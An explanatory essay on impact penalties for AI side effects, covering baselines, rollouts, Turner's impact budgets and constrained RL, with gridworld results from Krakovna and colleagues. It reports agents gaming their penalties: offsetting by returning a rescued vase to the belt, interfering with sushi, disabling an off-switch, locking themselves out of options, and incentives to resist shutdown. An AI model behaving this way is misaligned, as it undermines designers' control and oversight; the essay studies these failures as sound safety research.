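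In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) relied less on a perfect model. Their agent learned from experience what happens when it does nothing (a noop), and it assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. With a baseline that ran from the start of the episode instead of from the previous step, this learned model gave similar results to an exact model in their small grid worlds. The assumption is risky for delayed effects, since an agent that has never waited beside a vase on a conveyor belt will predict that the vase stays where it is.

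Chance events cause another problem, even if the model is accurate. In an example from the same paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If the agent samples the two rollouts independently, the vase breaks in one but not the other 18% of the time, even though the agent has done nothing. Averaging over many rollouts removes this noise, but it can also hide what the agent does. If the agent stops the person from breaking the vase in those 10% of cases but breaks it itself in a different 10%, the averages stay the same.

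Krakovna and colleagues would therefore compare the two futures under the same chance events, so that the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities of different outcomes, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. They suggested this for chaotic worlds and knew of no impact measure that had used it.

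### Paying once, in advance

Even with perfect predictions, if a task requires an action with a harmful delayed effect, the agent incurs the penalty when it takes that action and then has no reason to prevent the harm.

Vika illustrates this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store, and Krakovna and colleagues work through a version in which wind can blow in and break a vase. When the agent opens the door, the rollout from the actual state contains a broken vase and the rollout from the baseline doesn't. Counting only the vase and ignoring discounting, the penalty is 1. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the baseline rollout now contains the broken vase too, and leaving the door open adds nothing to the penalty.

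Closing the door doesn't remove the first penalty. If the deviation measure counts only losses, the total penalty is 1 whether or not the agent closes the door, and closing it takes an extra step. If the measure also counts gains, saving the vase adds another 1 to the penalty, because the actual future is better than the baseline. Either way, the agent does best by leaving the door open.

In Vika's second example, an agent drives along a straight road from A to B. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed by default. Further along is a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent incurs the penalty then. When the car reaches the light, the collision is already the default outcome, so driving on incurs no new penalty and stopping may incur one.

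Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help. Suppose reaching B earns 50 points, stopping at the light loses 1, and the collision has a deviation of 1, which the agent multiplies by $\beta$. The measure counts only losses, and there is no discounting.

| Behaviour | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at A | 0 | 0 |
| Drives through the red light | $50-\beta$ | $50-\beta$ |
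| Stops, then drives on | $49-\beta$ | 49 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent drives through the light if $\beta$ is below 50 and stays at A if $\beta$ is above 50. It never stops for the pedestrian, because driving on is always worth 1 point more. Under the initial inaction baseline, with the collision penalized once, the agent stops whenever $\beta$ is above 1. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial inaction baseline for this reason, although it can give the agent an incentive to undo the effects its task was meant to achieve.

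For the same reason, the stepwise baseline absorbs whatever other systems do once the agent has set them going.

In the comments on Vika's post, a reader called adamShimi suggested comparing both braking and doing nothing with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. The agent is running now and could keep running, so allowing a shutdown would count as a large change.

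### Predicting what the agent will do next

Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its action. In their example, an agent considers jumping, but the rollout doesn't let it prepare for the landing, so the predicted outcome may be a crash that would never happen. Under the same assumption, the impact measure penalizes the agent in the previous examples for a broken vase or a collision even if the agent intends to close the door or stop at the light.

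They suggest using the agent's current policy to predict what follows its action, while still using inaction for the baseline. In the door example, the penalty for opening the door would then depend on whether the agent was going to close it.

| Rollout after the agent's action | What the measure counts | Total if the agent closes the door | Total if it leaves the door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Losses only | 1 | 1 |
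| Inaction | Gains and losses | 2 | 1 |
| Current policy | Losses only | 0 | 1 |
| Current policy | Gains and losses | 1 | 1 |

The change gives the agent a reason to close the door only if the measure ignores gains. If gains count, the totals are equal, and the extra step still makes it better to leave the door open.

Even when only losses count, the agent has to keep to its plan to close the door. Once it is outside, leaving the door open adds no penalty and saves a step, so an agent that reconsiders at every step will leave it open. An accurate prediction would include this change of plan, and the agent would incur the penalty when it opened the door. It would do better if it could commit in advance. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart_Armstrong (2020) discusses a related conflict between an agent's present and future preferences. He attributes it to penalties that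 optimize over the agent's possible policies, as attainable utility does, and not to resetting the baseline at every step.

Policy rollouts can also count the same harm repeatedly. Suppose the agent plans to break a vase at its tenth step. At each of the first ten steps, the future under its policy contains a broken vase and the future under inaction doesn't, so the agent incurs the penalty ten times. Letting the baseline follow the agent's policy after a single noop would not solve this, because the agent would usually carry out its plan one step later, and the two futures would be almost the same.

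Vika describes a way to apply the penalty only once, at the start. The agent picks a random number of steps, predicts where its own policy and inaction would each lead after that many steps, and compares the two states. This method needs a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts only need a model of what happens after a noop. The penalty, and therefore the agent's reward, also changes whenever training changes the policy.

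## Comparing with a fixed starting point: what it catches and what it distorts

A stepwise penalty needs rollouts because everything the agent changes becomes part of the baseline one step after the action. The agent can't alter the two fixed baselines, starting state and initial inaction, so they don't have this problem.

Suppose again that nothing evaporates from the reservoir, and that the agent's crack in the dam leaks 1 unit a step from the fifth step onward. In the history without the agent there is no crack, and the level stays at 100. The deviation is 16 at step 20 and 96 at step 100. Nobody has to foresee the leak when the agent makes the crack, because the penalty rises as the water drains. The agent also has a reason to repair the dam, because a repair at step 20 keeps the deviation at 16 instead of letting it climb for another 80 steps.

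If the agent finishes its task at step 4 and the episode ends, no water has leaked yet, so the penalty is zero. An agent that can choose when to finish could exploit this. A rollout from the final state would catch the leak, but it would again require the long forecast.

The two fixed baselines give the same numbers here because only the agent changes anything. When the world also changes by itself, their numbers differ, and each baseline creates a different bad incentive.

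### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues built the Sushi environment, a small grid world that represents a restaurant with a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

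The agent's task doesn't involve the sushi. But under the starting state baseline, once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains sushi, so it gets the same penalty as if it had destroyed the sushi itself. The agent therefore does better by taking the sushi away from the person. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

Slow drift strengthens the incentive because the penalty grows with it. If the reservoir loses 1 unit a step to evaporation, an agent that does nothing for ten steps incurs a total penalty of 55. It could avoid most of that by covering the water. The town might welcome the cover, while the customer in the restaurant would not want to lose lunch, but interfering lowers the agent's penalty in both cases.

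In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the term that concerns its impact. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the discounted total of that term under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as endless noops. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ satisfies

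$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0)>W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, an agent with no task should have nothing to gain by departing from the default.

Their smallest example has two states. The world moves permanently from $x_0$ to $x_1$ unless the agent keeps acting to hold it in $x_0$. The agent earns a reward for keeping possible future goals within reach, and $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that a future task will call for $x_0$ or for $x_1$. Both states are reachable from $x_0$, but only $x_1$ is reachable from $x_1$. The agent gains by holding the world in place whenever

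$$F(0)>(1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that simply values open options will block irreversible drift away from $x_0$ when as few as about 1% of future tasks need $x_0$. So it will block almost any irreversible drift.

The initial inaction baseline removes this incentive in a deterministic world. If the agent does nothing, the actual state and the baseline are identical at every step, so the deviation is zero, and no other policy can get below zero. (Chance events complicate this, as in the case of the person who sometimes knocks over a vase.)

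A death that happens while the agent is doing nothing is not part of the agent's impact, because the baseline is not a standard of good performance. Vika made this point in reply to a reader who asked about bad defaults.

### Offsetting

In the Vase environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Designers would want the agent to do this and then stay put.

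As with the rescue robot described earlier, the initial inaction baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the vase stays whole. Once the agent has its reward, it therefore does better to put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*.

Adjusting the weight $\beta$ doesn't help. Suppose, for example, that the rescue earns 50 points, each step with the vase off the belt has a deviation of 0.5, and 18 steps remain. The agent gets $50-9\beta$ if it leaves the vase off, $50-\beta$ if it puts the vase back after two steps, and 0 if it never touches the vase. The vase breaks in either case, because the agent rescues it and then puts it back for any $\beta$ between 0 and 50, and leaves it on the belt from the start for any $\beta$ above 50.

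The initial inaction baseline therefore keeps all of the agent's accumulated effects in the comparison, including those the task was meant to produce.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions by pairing each of the three baselines with each of three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They ran the reachability measures both with a discount factor of 0.99 and without discounting, but ran attainable utility only with discounting because the undiscounted version had trouble converging. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also compared a version that counts only losses with one that counts absolute differences.

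The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimates from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Over the first 9,000, the share of random exploratory actions fell steadily from 100% to zero, and over the last 1,000 the agent followed what it had learned. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

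A performance function hidden from the agent scored whether the agent had done the job the way the designer wanted. On the scaled version, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the behaviour that the environment tests for. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ that gave the best hidden score over the last 100 episodes, so each result is close to the best that the penalty could achieve. A designer without such a score to tune against could do worse.

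In the third environment, Box, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer path lets the agent push the box to the right, where it can still be moved.

| Environment and deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
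|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: unreachability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sushi: relative reachability, attainable utility | Interferes | Passes | Passes |
| Vase: discounted unreachability and relative reachability | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| Vase: undiscounted unreachability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, losses only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, absolute | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
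| Vase: attainable utility, losses only | Passes | Mixed | Passes |
| Vase: attainable utility, absolute | Passes | Offsets | Passes |
| Box: unreachability | Box stuck | Box stuck | Box stuck |
| Box: relative reachability, attainable utility | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box. So in Sushi and Vase, the penalty caused the failures by making a mostly harmless agent take the sushi or break the vase. Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage that the agent would otherwise do.

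Unreachability passes Sushi under the starting state baseline only because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described this as an artefact of the grid world.

The other case is undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses, which passes Vase under the initial inaction baseline. The agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt makes no state unreachable, and there is no penalty to offset. But for the same reason, this measure never penalizes a gradual change that the agent could still undo, however much work that would take.

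Krakovna and colleagues also tested the penalties in the off-switch environment. With the starting state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that count only losses, but not under the versions that count absolute differences. This reverses the pattern in Vase, where counting absolute differences led to offsetting.

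No combination with a fixed baseline passed the tests in all four environments. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility passed in the three environments for which the paper reports stepwise results. These results were the paper's case for the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna later said she had concluded at the time that it was clearly better.

These experiments barely test slow accumulation. Each environment tests for one event (a person eats the sushi, a vase breaks or a box gets stuck), and in Vase an episode lasts only 20 steps. No agent could do a small amount of damage a thousand times. The Vase test also depended on a patch to the environment. Krakovna told the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the agent in her first version repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off again, collecting the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt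 so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. By 2021 she was less enthusiastic about that test and thought the reward function was badly designed.

### Saturation

A fixed baseline keeps old damage in the comparison, but new damage adds to the penalty only if the deviation measure can still rise. A measure at or near its maximum is *saturated*.

The Box results show this on a small scale. An agent that pushes the box to the right ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the starting position, so unreachability is already 1. Pushing the box into the corner also gives 1. The agent takes the shorter path because the worse outcome adds no penalty.

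Krakovna and colleagues came closer to testing accumulation in their 2020 paper. They modified the puzzle game Sokoban to contain two boxes and two coins, or three of each. The agent had to collect all the coins, which vanished once collected, so the task required irreversible actions. One agent received an extra reward for keeping the starting state reachable. Collecting the first coin made that state unreachable, so the agent lost the extra reward and had no further incentive to avoid other irreversible changes. It left two boxes stuck in the two-box version and three in the three-box version, as many as an agent with no extra reward.

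Drift can saturate the measure before the agent has done anything. In any world with an irreversible process, such as a fire burning down or a person eating lunch, the starting state soon becomes unreachable. The unreachability measure then stays at its maximum of 1, and the agent can do any amount of damage without increasing its penalty.

Reversible damage also saturates a discounted measure, but gradually. If returning to the baseline takes $N$ steps, unreachability is $1-\gamma_r^N$. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, damage that takes 100 steps to reverse scores 0.63, and damage that takes 500 steps scores 0.993. Increasing the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 adds less than 0.007.

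Relative reachability postpones the problem. In the room full of vases, breaking the $k$-th vase adds $2^{-k}$ to the deviation. Suppose the penalty has weight 1 and applies at each of 100 remaining steps, and the agent loses 1 point by walking around a vase. Breaking the sixth vase would add about 1.6 to the total penalty, so the agent walks around it. But if the task requires breaking six vases, breaking the seventh adds only about 0.8, so the agent breaks it and every other vase in its way.

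A fixed baseline catches accumulation only if the measure keeps rising as the changes add up. For example, the drop in a reservoir's water level from its starting point keeps growing until the reservoir is empty.

### When undoing an effect is the right thing to do

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues treated offsetting as a fault. A year later Krakovna argued that people sometimes want it, depending on whether the effect being undone is part of the task's objective. The agent in the door example should close the door behind it, because opening the door was only a means of getting out, but the agent that rescues a vase should leave it intact, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. The initial inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo its effect in both cases, while the stepwise baseline discourages it in both.

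Her solution keeps the initial inaction baseline and changes the task reward. The Vase agent misbehaves because it gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, but none for the vase being whole afterwards. If it got a reward in every state where the task is complete, it would lose that reward by undoing the task.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points once, and the other numbers stay as above. Leaving the vase off for 18 steps is worth $18(1-0.5\beta)$, and putting it back after two steps is worth $2(1-0.5\beta)$. The agent therefore leaves the vase off for any $\beta$ below 2, which is the right behaviour, whereas no weight produced it with the one-time reward.

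Vika's argument for this division of labour is that a reward function can't list everything the agent should avoid, but describing what the agent should achieve is its proper job. (For tasks where such a reward is impractical, she also suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward.)

An achievement is harder to describe when its benefits arrive slowly. Filan raised this with Krakovna, using the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People who would have died go on living and doing things. None of this happens in the history without the agent, so the deviation from the initial inaction baseline grows every year, and an agent that is still running has more and more to offset. To prevent this, the reward would have to cover all those later benefits. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and said she didn't have a good answer.

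Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding completed states:

- States in which the task is complete can still contain harmful side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it seek those states and ignore the harm.
- Many tasks have no point of completion. A trading system or a power-station controller earns its reward bit by bit, so there is no finished state to reward.
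- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

The objection about tasks without an end seems to me the most serious for gradual change, because an agent with a continuing job has the most time to accumulate small effects.

 Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

One proposal assumes that the designer has a causal graph of the environment, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The consequences of the task are whatever lies downstream of the goal state. The baseline should stop the agent from interfering with those consequences and let it undo everything else. In the door example, the open door causes the draught that breaks the vase, and the agent's arrival at the store does not, so the agent may close the door.

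Lindner and colleagues' proposal needs a causal graph, which designers of real systems rarely have. It covers only tasks with a goal state and leaves open how to handle others. It also seems to prevent the agent from undoing some harm. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna discussed an agent that sets up a nuclear power plant, which causes pollution that people would want the agent to clean up. If the goal state is a working plant, the pollution and the electricity are both downstream of it. The rule would then stop the agent from cleaning up the pollution, which builds up for as long as the plant runs.

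### The future-task method

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can't put flowers in that vase when someone later asks it to.

The agent therefore receives an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. Each task $i$ is to reach one particular goal state, and the paper gives every task the same probability $F(i)$. If the agent would need $n$ steps to reach the goal, the task is worth $\gamma^n$. By itself, this reward leads to interference, as in the two-state example.

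The baseline policy corrects that in three steps:

1. While the agent works on its current task, a simulated reference agent follows the baseline policy from the same starting state for the same number of steps.
2. For each possible future task, the method imagines both agents heading for the goal from wherever they now stand.
3. The real agent earns the reward for that task only once both have arrived. If it gets there first, it has to wait.

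If the reference agent needs $n'$ steps, a future task in a deterministic world is worth

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}=\min\big(\gamma^{n},\gamma^{n'}\big)$$

The agent can therefore never gain by making a future task easier than it would have been by default. If the person eats the sushi in the default history, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs sushi, so saving the dish earns the real agent nothing. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this method removes interference incentives in deterministic worlds. They also showed that, in those worlds, it gives the same incentives as a version of relative reachability that counts only losses and uses the initial inaction baseline. The method therefore has the same flattening described above when damage accumulates.

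Because of the weighting over time, damage that builds up only towards the end of a long task also counts for very little. The extra reward has a factor of 1 in the final state and $1-\gamma$ in every earlier state, and the agent discounts both. After $T$ steps, the final state has a fraction $\gamma^T$ of the total weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, that is 82% in a task of 20 steps and less than 1% in a task of 500.

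The experiments compared an exact version with an approximation that uses a small neural network to estimate the value of each future task. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, or interferences for Sushi.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Starting state stays reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
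| Future tasks, exact, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline policy | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline policy | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Vase is a separate environment from the conveyor belt, with a stationary vase on the shortest path to the goal. The baseline policy changes the results only in Sushi, the one environment where something moves without the agent. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. The approximate agent did much better than an agent with no extra reward, but it still left about a third of the boxes stuck, compared with about a quarter when there were two boxes, though the environments are too few to show a trend.

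For these runs, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the approximate version. Unlike the tuning in the 2019 experiments, this didn't require knowing about the side effects, so a designer could do the same in practice.

The initial inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed, which can't be determined from the current state alone, so a reference agent has to run alongside the real one. Vika suggests a simpler alternative: draw one state at random from the history without the agent and use it as the baseline throughout. In an environment that changes on its own, this brings back part of the problem that the initial inaction baseline was meant to solve. If the state drawn is from step 50 of the evaporating reservoir, the baseline level is 50, and an agent that has done nothing for ten steps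 has an absolute deviation of 40.

### Lowering the penalty by giving up options

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Stuart Armstrong identifies a different way for an agent to reduce its penalty. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give something up now to restrict its later choices. His argument covers the two fixed baselines named in the title and the stepwise baseline named in the opening.

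In his example, a robot earns a reward for stepping on a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, stepping on a red button. The robot earns no reward for reaching the red button, but its penalty depends on how soon it could get there. It starts seven squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within three squares of the red one. A 46-step detour stays between seven and 30 squares from the red button.

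The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for every step that changes its distance from the red button. If the red button is worth 1 and the discount factor is $g$, the undiscounted sum of these penalties is $2(g^3-g^7)$ for the direct route and $2(g^7-g^{30})$ for the detour.

Now suppose that the robot can, without using any time, block itself from moving south for 12 steps, and that the last three moves to the red button are all south. Once it does this, the robot can't reach the red button in fewer than 15 steps, so it receives a single penalty of $g^7-g^{15}$. Walking to the blue button then adds no further penalty, because the robot would have to wait for the block to end wherever it stood.

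| Behaviour | Steps to the blue button | Total penalty with $g=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 8 | 0.60 |
| Detour | 46 | 0.42 |
| Blocks itself, then takes the direct route | 8 | 0.17 |

The robot gets the same reward as on the direct route, with less than a third of the penalty. This difference shrinks as $g$ approaches 1. Above about 0.84, the detour no longer has a lower penalty than the direct route, but blocking itself still beats both.

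Both fixed baselines compare the real robot with one that stays seven squares from the red button throughout. On seven of the eight steps of the direct route, the real robot could reach the button sooner than the baseline robot could, and with $g=0.8$ the penalties add up to about 1.04. If it could make itself permanently unable to reach the red button in fewer than seven steps, it could walk past without incurring those penalties. Armstrong points out that people usually restrict their future selves to prevent something they might otherwise do, whereas this robot would never have gone to the red button anyway. The restriction would therefore leave its actual behaviour unchanged.

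This weakens the main advantage of a fixed baseline, which is that the agent has to reverse accumulated change to lower its penalty. Suppose an agent has taken control of a hundred machines, one at a time, and the penalty compares what it could now attain with what it could have attained if it had done nothing. The agent could lower the penalty by giving the machines back, but it could also keep them and lock itself out for long enough that discounting brings its attainable utility down to the baseline.

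A commenter on Armstrong's post thought such restrictions could sometimes be welcome, since an agent might give up general power in exchange for power in one narrow area. Whether that is a good trade depends on how firmly the restriction holds. A penalty on a reservoir's water level doesn't have this loophole, because the level doesn't depend on what the agent can do next.

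## Running totals and impact budgets

Under a fixed baseline, an agent can later lower its penalty by reversing what it did or by giving up options. Storing a running total of past penalties prevents this, because later actions can only add to it. Turner's first version of attainable utility preservation, from 2018, kept such a total and gave the agent an impact budget meant to last a long time.

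### The 2018 design

Turner wanted designers to know, before switching an agent on, the most impact it could have. For each action in a plan, his agent compares two predicted futures. In one, it follows the plan through that action. In the other, it stops just before that action. Both futures then continue with noops until the plan would have ended, and the penalty is the absolute difference in attainable utility between them. The comparison covers every utility function that a computer could calculate, with less weight on those that need longer programs. The utilities and the penalty all lie between 0 and 1.

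To set the size of the budget, Turner needed a unit. He imagined a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the *impact unit*, and the designer allows the agent $N$ of them. If $u$ is the utility of the task, also between 0 and 1, a plan scores

$$u(\text{plan})-\sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

The agent takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, then plans again, which creates a loophole. Suppose that pressing a button has a scaled penalty of 0.1 and an expected utility of 0.5. The agent would never plan more than five presses, but if each press fails, it can replan each time and keep pressing forever.

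Turner therefore had the agent keep a running total of the scaled penalties for its past actions. The agent subtracts this total from the score of every plan except one that consists entirely of noops. The total resets to zero at the end of each *epoch*, a period much longer than the agent's plans, such as 100 years.

In his worked example, an agent can knock over a bucket, which paints the square beside it, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its task is to get the square painted. The penalty gives equal weight to four utility functions, each of which equals 1 under a different condition: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, or the agent is outside it. The impact unit is 0.5, $N$ is 1, and the stored total starts at zero.

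| Action | What the agent can no longer attain | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Task utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint | Unpainted square | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Enter the closet | Painted square, being outside | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent paints the square and then does nothing.

The stored total is now 0.5. Entering the closet would add another 0.5, because the square stays painted and the agent would lose only the option of being outside. To extend the example, suppose that entering the closet would now bring 0.7 of extra utility. If the penalty were just the new 0.5, the agent would gain 0.2 by going in. Adding the stored total raises the penalty to 1, so the agent would lose 0.3 by going in and stays out.

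### Why the total can't fall or exceed the budget

Every penalty is an absolute value, so the running total can never decrease. Undoing a change therefore uses more of the budget instead of restoring it.

The total is limited because $u$ gives a plan at most 1 for the task. If the plan's scaled penalties add up to more than 1, its score is negative. Doing nothing never scores below 0, so the agent never chooses such a plan. The stored total counts against every new plan, so past and planned penalties together can't exceed $N$ impact units over the whole epoch.

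A stepwise penalty without a budget doesn't limit the agent's total impact, so the agent in an earlier example could pump the reservoir dry. In the 2018 design, the task utility cannot exceed 1 however much water the agent pumps, while the penalties keep adding up.

The budget also sets the penalty for each unit of impact. Each unit reduces the agent's utility by $1/N$, so with $N=1{,}000$ the agent causes one unit of impact only if it gains more than 0.001 utility from it. Raising $N$ both increases the limit and lowers the penalty per unit. Turner proposed starting with a small $N$ and raising it slowly until the agent became useful. A reader objected that people would be tempted to keep raising it, and Turner accepted that this was a risk.

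The stored total can also make the agent stop working long before its budget runs out. Suppose the total is 0.6 and the agent could run an errand worth 0.3 with a scaled penalty of 0.01. The errand scores $0.3-0.01-0.6=-0.31$, while doing nothing scores 0, because the score for a plan of noops doesn't include the stored total. The agent therefore stays idle with 40% of its budget unused, and from then on it acts only for gains of more than 0.6.

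### What the budget leaves open

The limit applies to each epoch separately. Suppose an agent has a budget of 20 units of water per epoch and takes 15 from a 100-unit reservoir in each one. It stays within its budget, but only 10 units remain after six epochs. Longer epochs make resets less frequent, but an agent with a century-long epoch could use its whole budget on the first day, because the budget limits the total and not the rate.

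Turner noted that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the end of an epoch approaches, so an agent might wait until late in the epoch to act. It might also arrange for an effect to appear after the epoch has ended. A window that always reaches the same distance ahead would remove the deadline, but Turner thought it would make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time.

To catch such tricks, he suggested giving a scaled penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't make the task more attainable within the epoch than a noop would. An action whose only purpose is to delay an effect would receive this penalty. The check is less useful when actions are coarse, because a single action like "go to the store and buy food" can both advance the task and include a trick.

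The whole budget also depends on the paperclip device. If the impact unit in the painting example were 0.2 instead of 0.5, painting would have a scaled penalty of 1.25, so the agent would never do it. An agent that could increase the unit would increase its own budget, so Turner gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action expected to do that. As a further precaution, the agent could use the smallest nonzero unit it had ever calculated. A single estimate that was too low would then permanently shrink the budget, which is safe but could leave the agent useless.

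If the unit is zero, the agent gives every action except the noop a penalty of 1.01, so it does nothing. The unit would be zero for an agent with perfect control over every particle, because it could reverse anything it did. It would also be zero for an agent certain it would be shut down before the end of the epoch.

Harmless activity uses up the budget too. Suppose an agent with a budget of 20 units borrows 1 unit of water every morning and returns it every evening. The water level is never more than 1 unit from where it started, but the budget runs out after ten days. If only losses counted, it would last twenty days. Limiting the net change instead would let the agent continue indefinitely, but would bring back the incentive to offset earlier changes.

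The later per-step version has no budget, stored total or epochs. Its penalties still add up, but its task reward has no limit, so the agent can keep working and earn more reward to offset them.

### Limits on expected cost

Reinforcement learning has another way to limit a total. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, each step has a reward and a separate cost. As *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) writes it, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with

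$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

$J_R$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. A designer could use any of the stepwise penalties above as the cost.

One common method turns the limit back into a penalty. The agent maximizes $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$, and the training algorithm raises $\lambda$ whenever the estimated total impact is above the budget. The designer chooses the acceptable total impact, and training finds the weight $\lambda$. Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, instead limits how far the policy can change in each update, to keep the policy's total impact within or close to the budget throughout training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that practical versions rely on approximations.

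Unlike Turner's agent, an agent in this framework loses no reward for costs below $d$, so it has no reason to save water if it can stay within the budget without doing so.

The survey also warns that a limit on the expected total doesn't guarantee that any given episode is safe. The table shows three rules applied to the reservoir in 100-step episodes.

| Rule | Drains 1 unit at every step | Drains 20 units in one step, then stops | Drains 1 unit at every step, but only in one episode out of ten |
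|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 unit in any step | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| At most 20 units per episode on average | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most 20 units in every episode | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

With only a step limit, the agent can still empty the reservoir slowly, and a limit on the average lets it do so in occasional episodes. Only the limit on every episode prevents both. A designer who also cares about sudden changes would need to add a step limit.

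*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) enforces a budget on every episode by rewarding the agent only if the whole episode stays within it. Once the agent exceeds the budget, it gets no reward for that episode whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit its side effects for the rest of the episode.

Discounting weakens any of these budgets when the task has no end. With a discount factor of 0.99 for damage, 1 unit of damage at every step forever has a discounted total of 100. A budget of 100 on that total would therefore allow the damage to continue forever. To limit accumulated damage, the designer has to add it up without discounting.

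### Budgets for language-model agents

Recent work applies cumulative limits to agents built on large language models, which act by calling tools such as web browsers and databases. Most of these limits are on resources. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets a hard limit on what an agent may spend on tool calls, and *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) adds up requests, delays and failures over long browsing sessions. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses Altman's framework to limit harmful text, treating each word or word fragment as an action.

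Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, come closer to an impact budget. Their system gives an agent one safety budget for a whole workflow, the series of steps that completes a user's request. Before each step, it does the following:

1. It generates several possible outputs for the proposed action and gives each a risk cost. The cost combines fixed rules, such as whether the action sends private data to an outside address, with a score from a language model.
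2. It averages the costs of the worst outcomes, with the most weight on the very worst.
3. If this average is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the step, and the system deducts the cost from the budget.
4. If the average is above the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and asks for a different action. After about three failed attempts, it ends the workflow with a safe default response.

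An ordinary average can hide the worst outcomes. If a step has a 5% chance of a cost of 30 and a 95% chance of no cost, its average cost is only 1.5. But the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 30, which is more than the whole budget of about 20 that Pan and colleagues found to work best.

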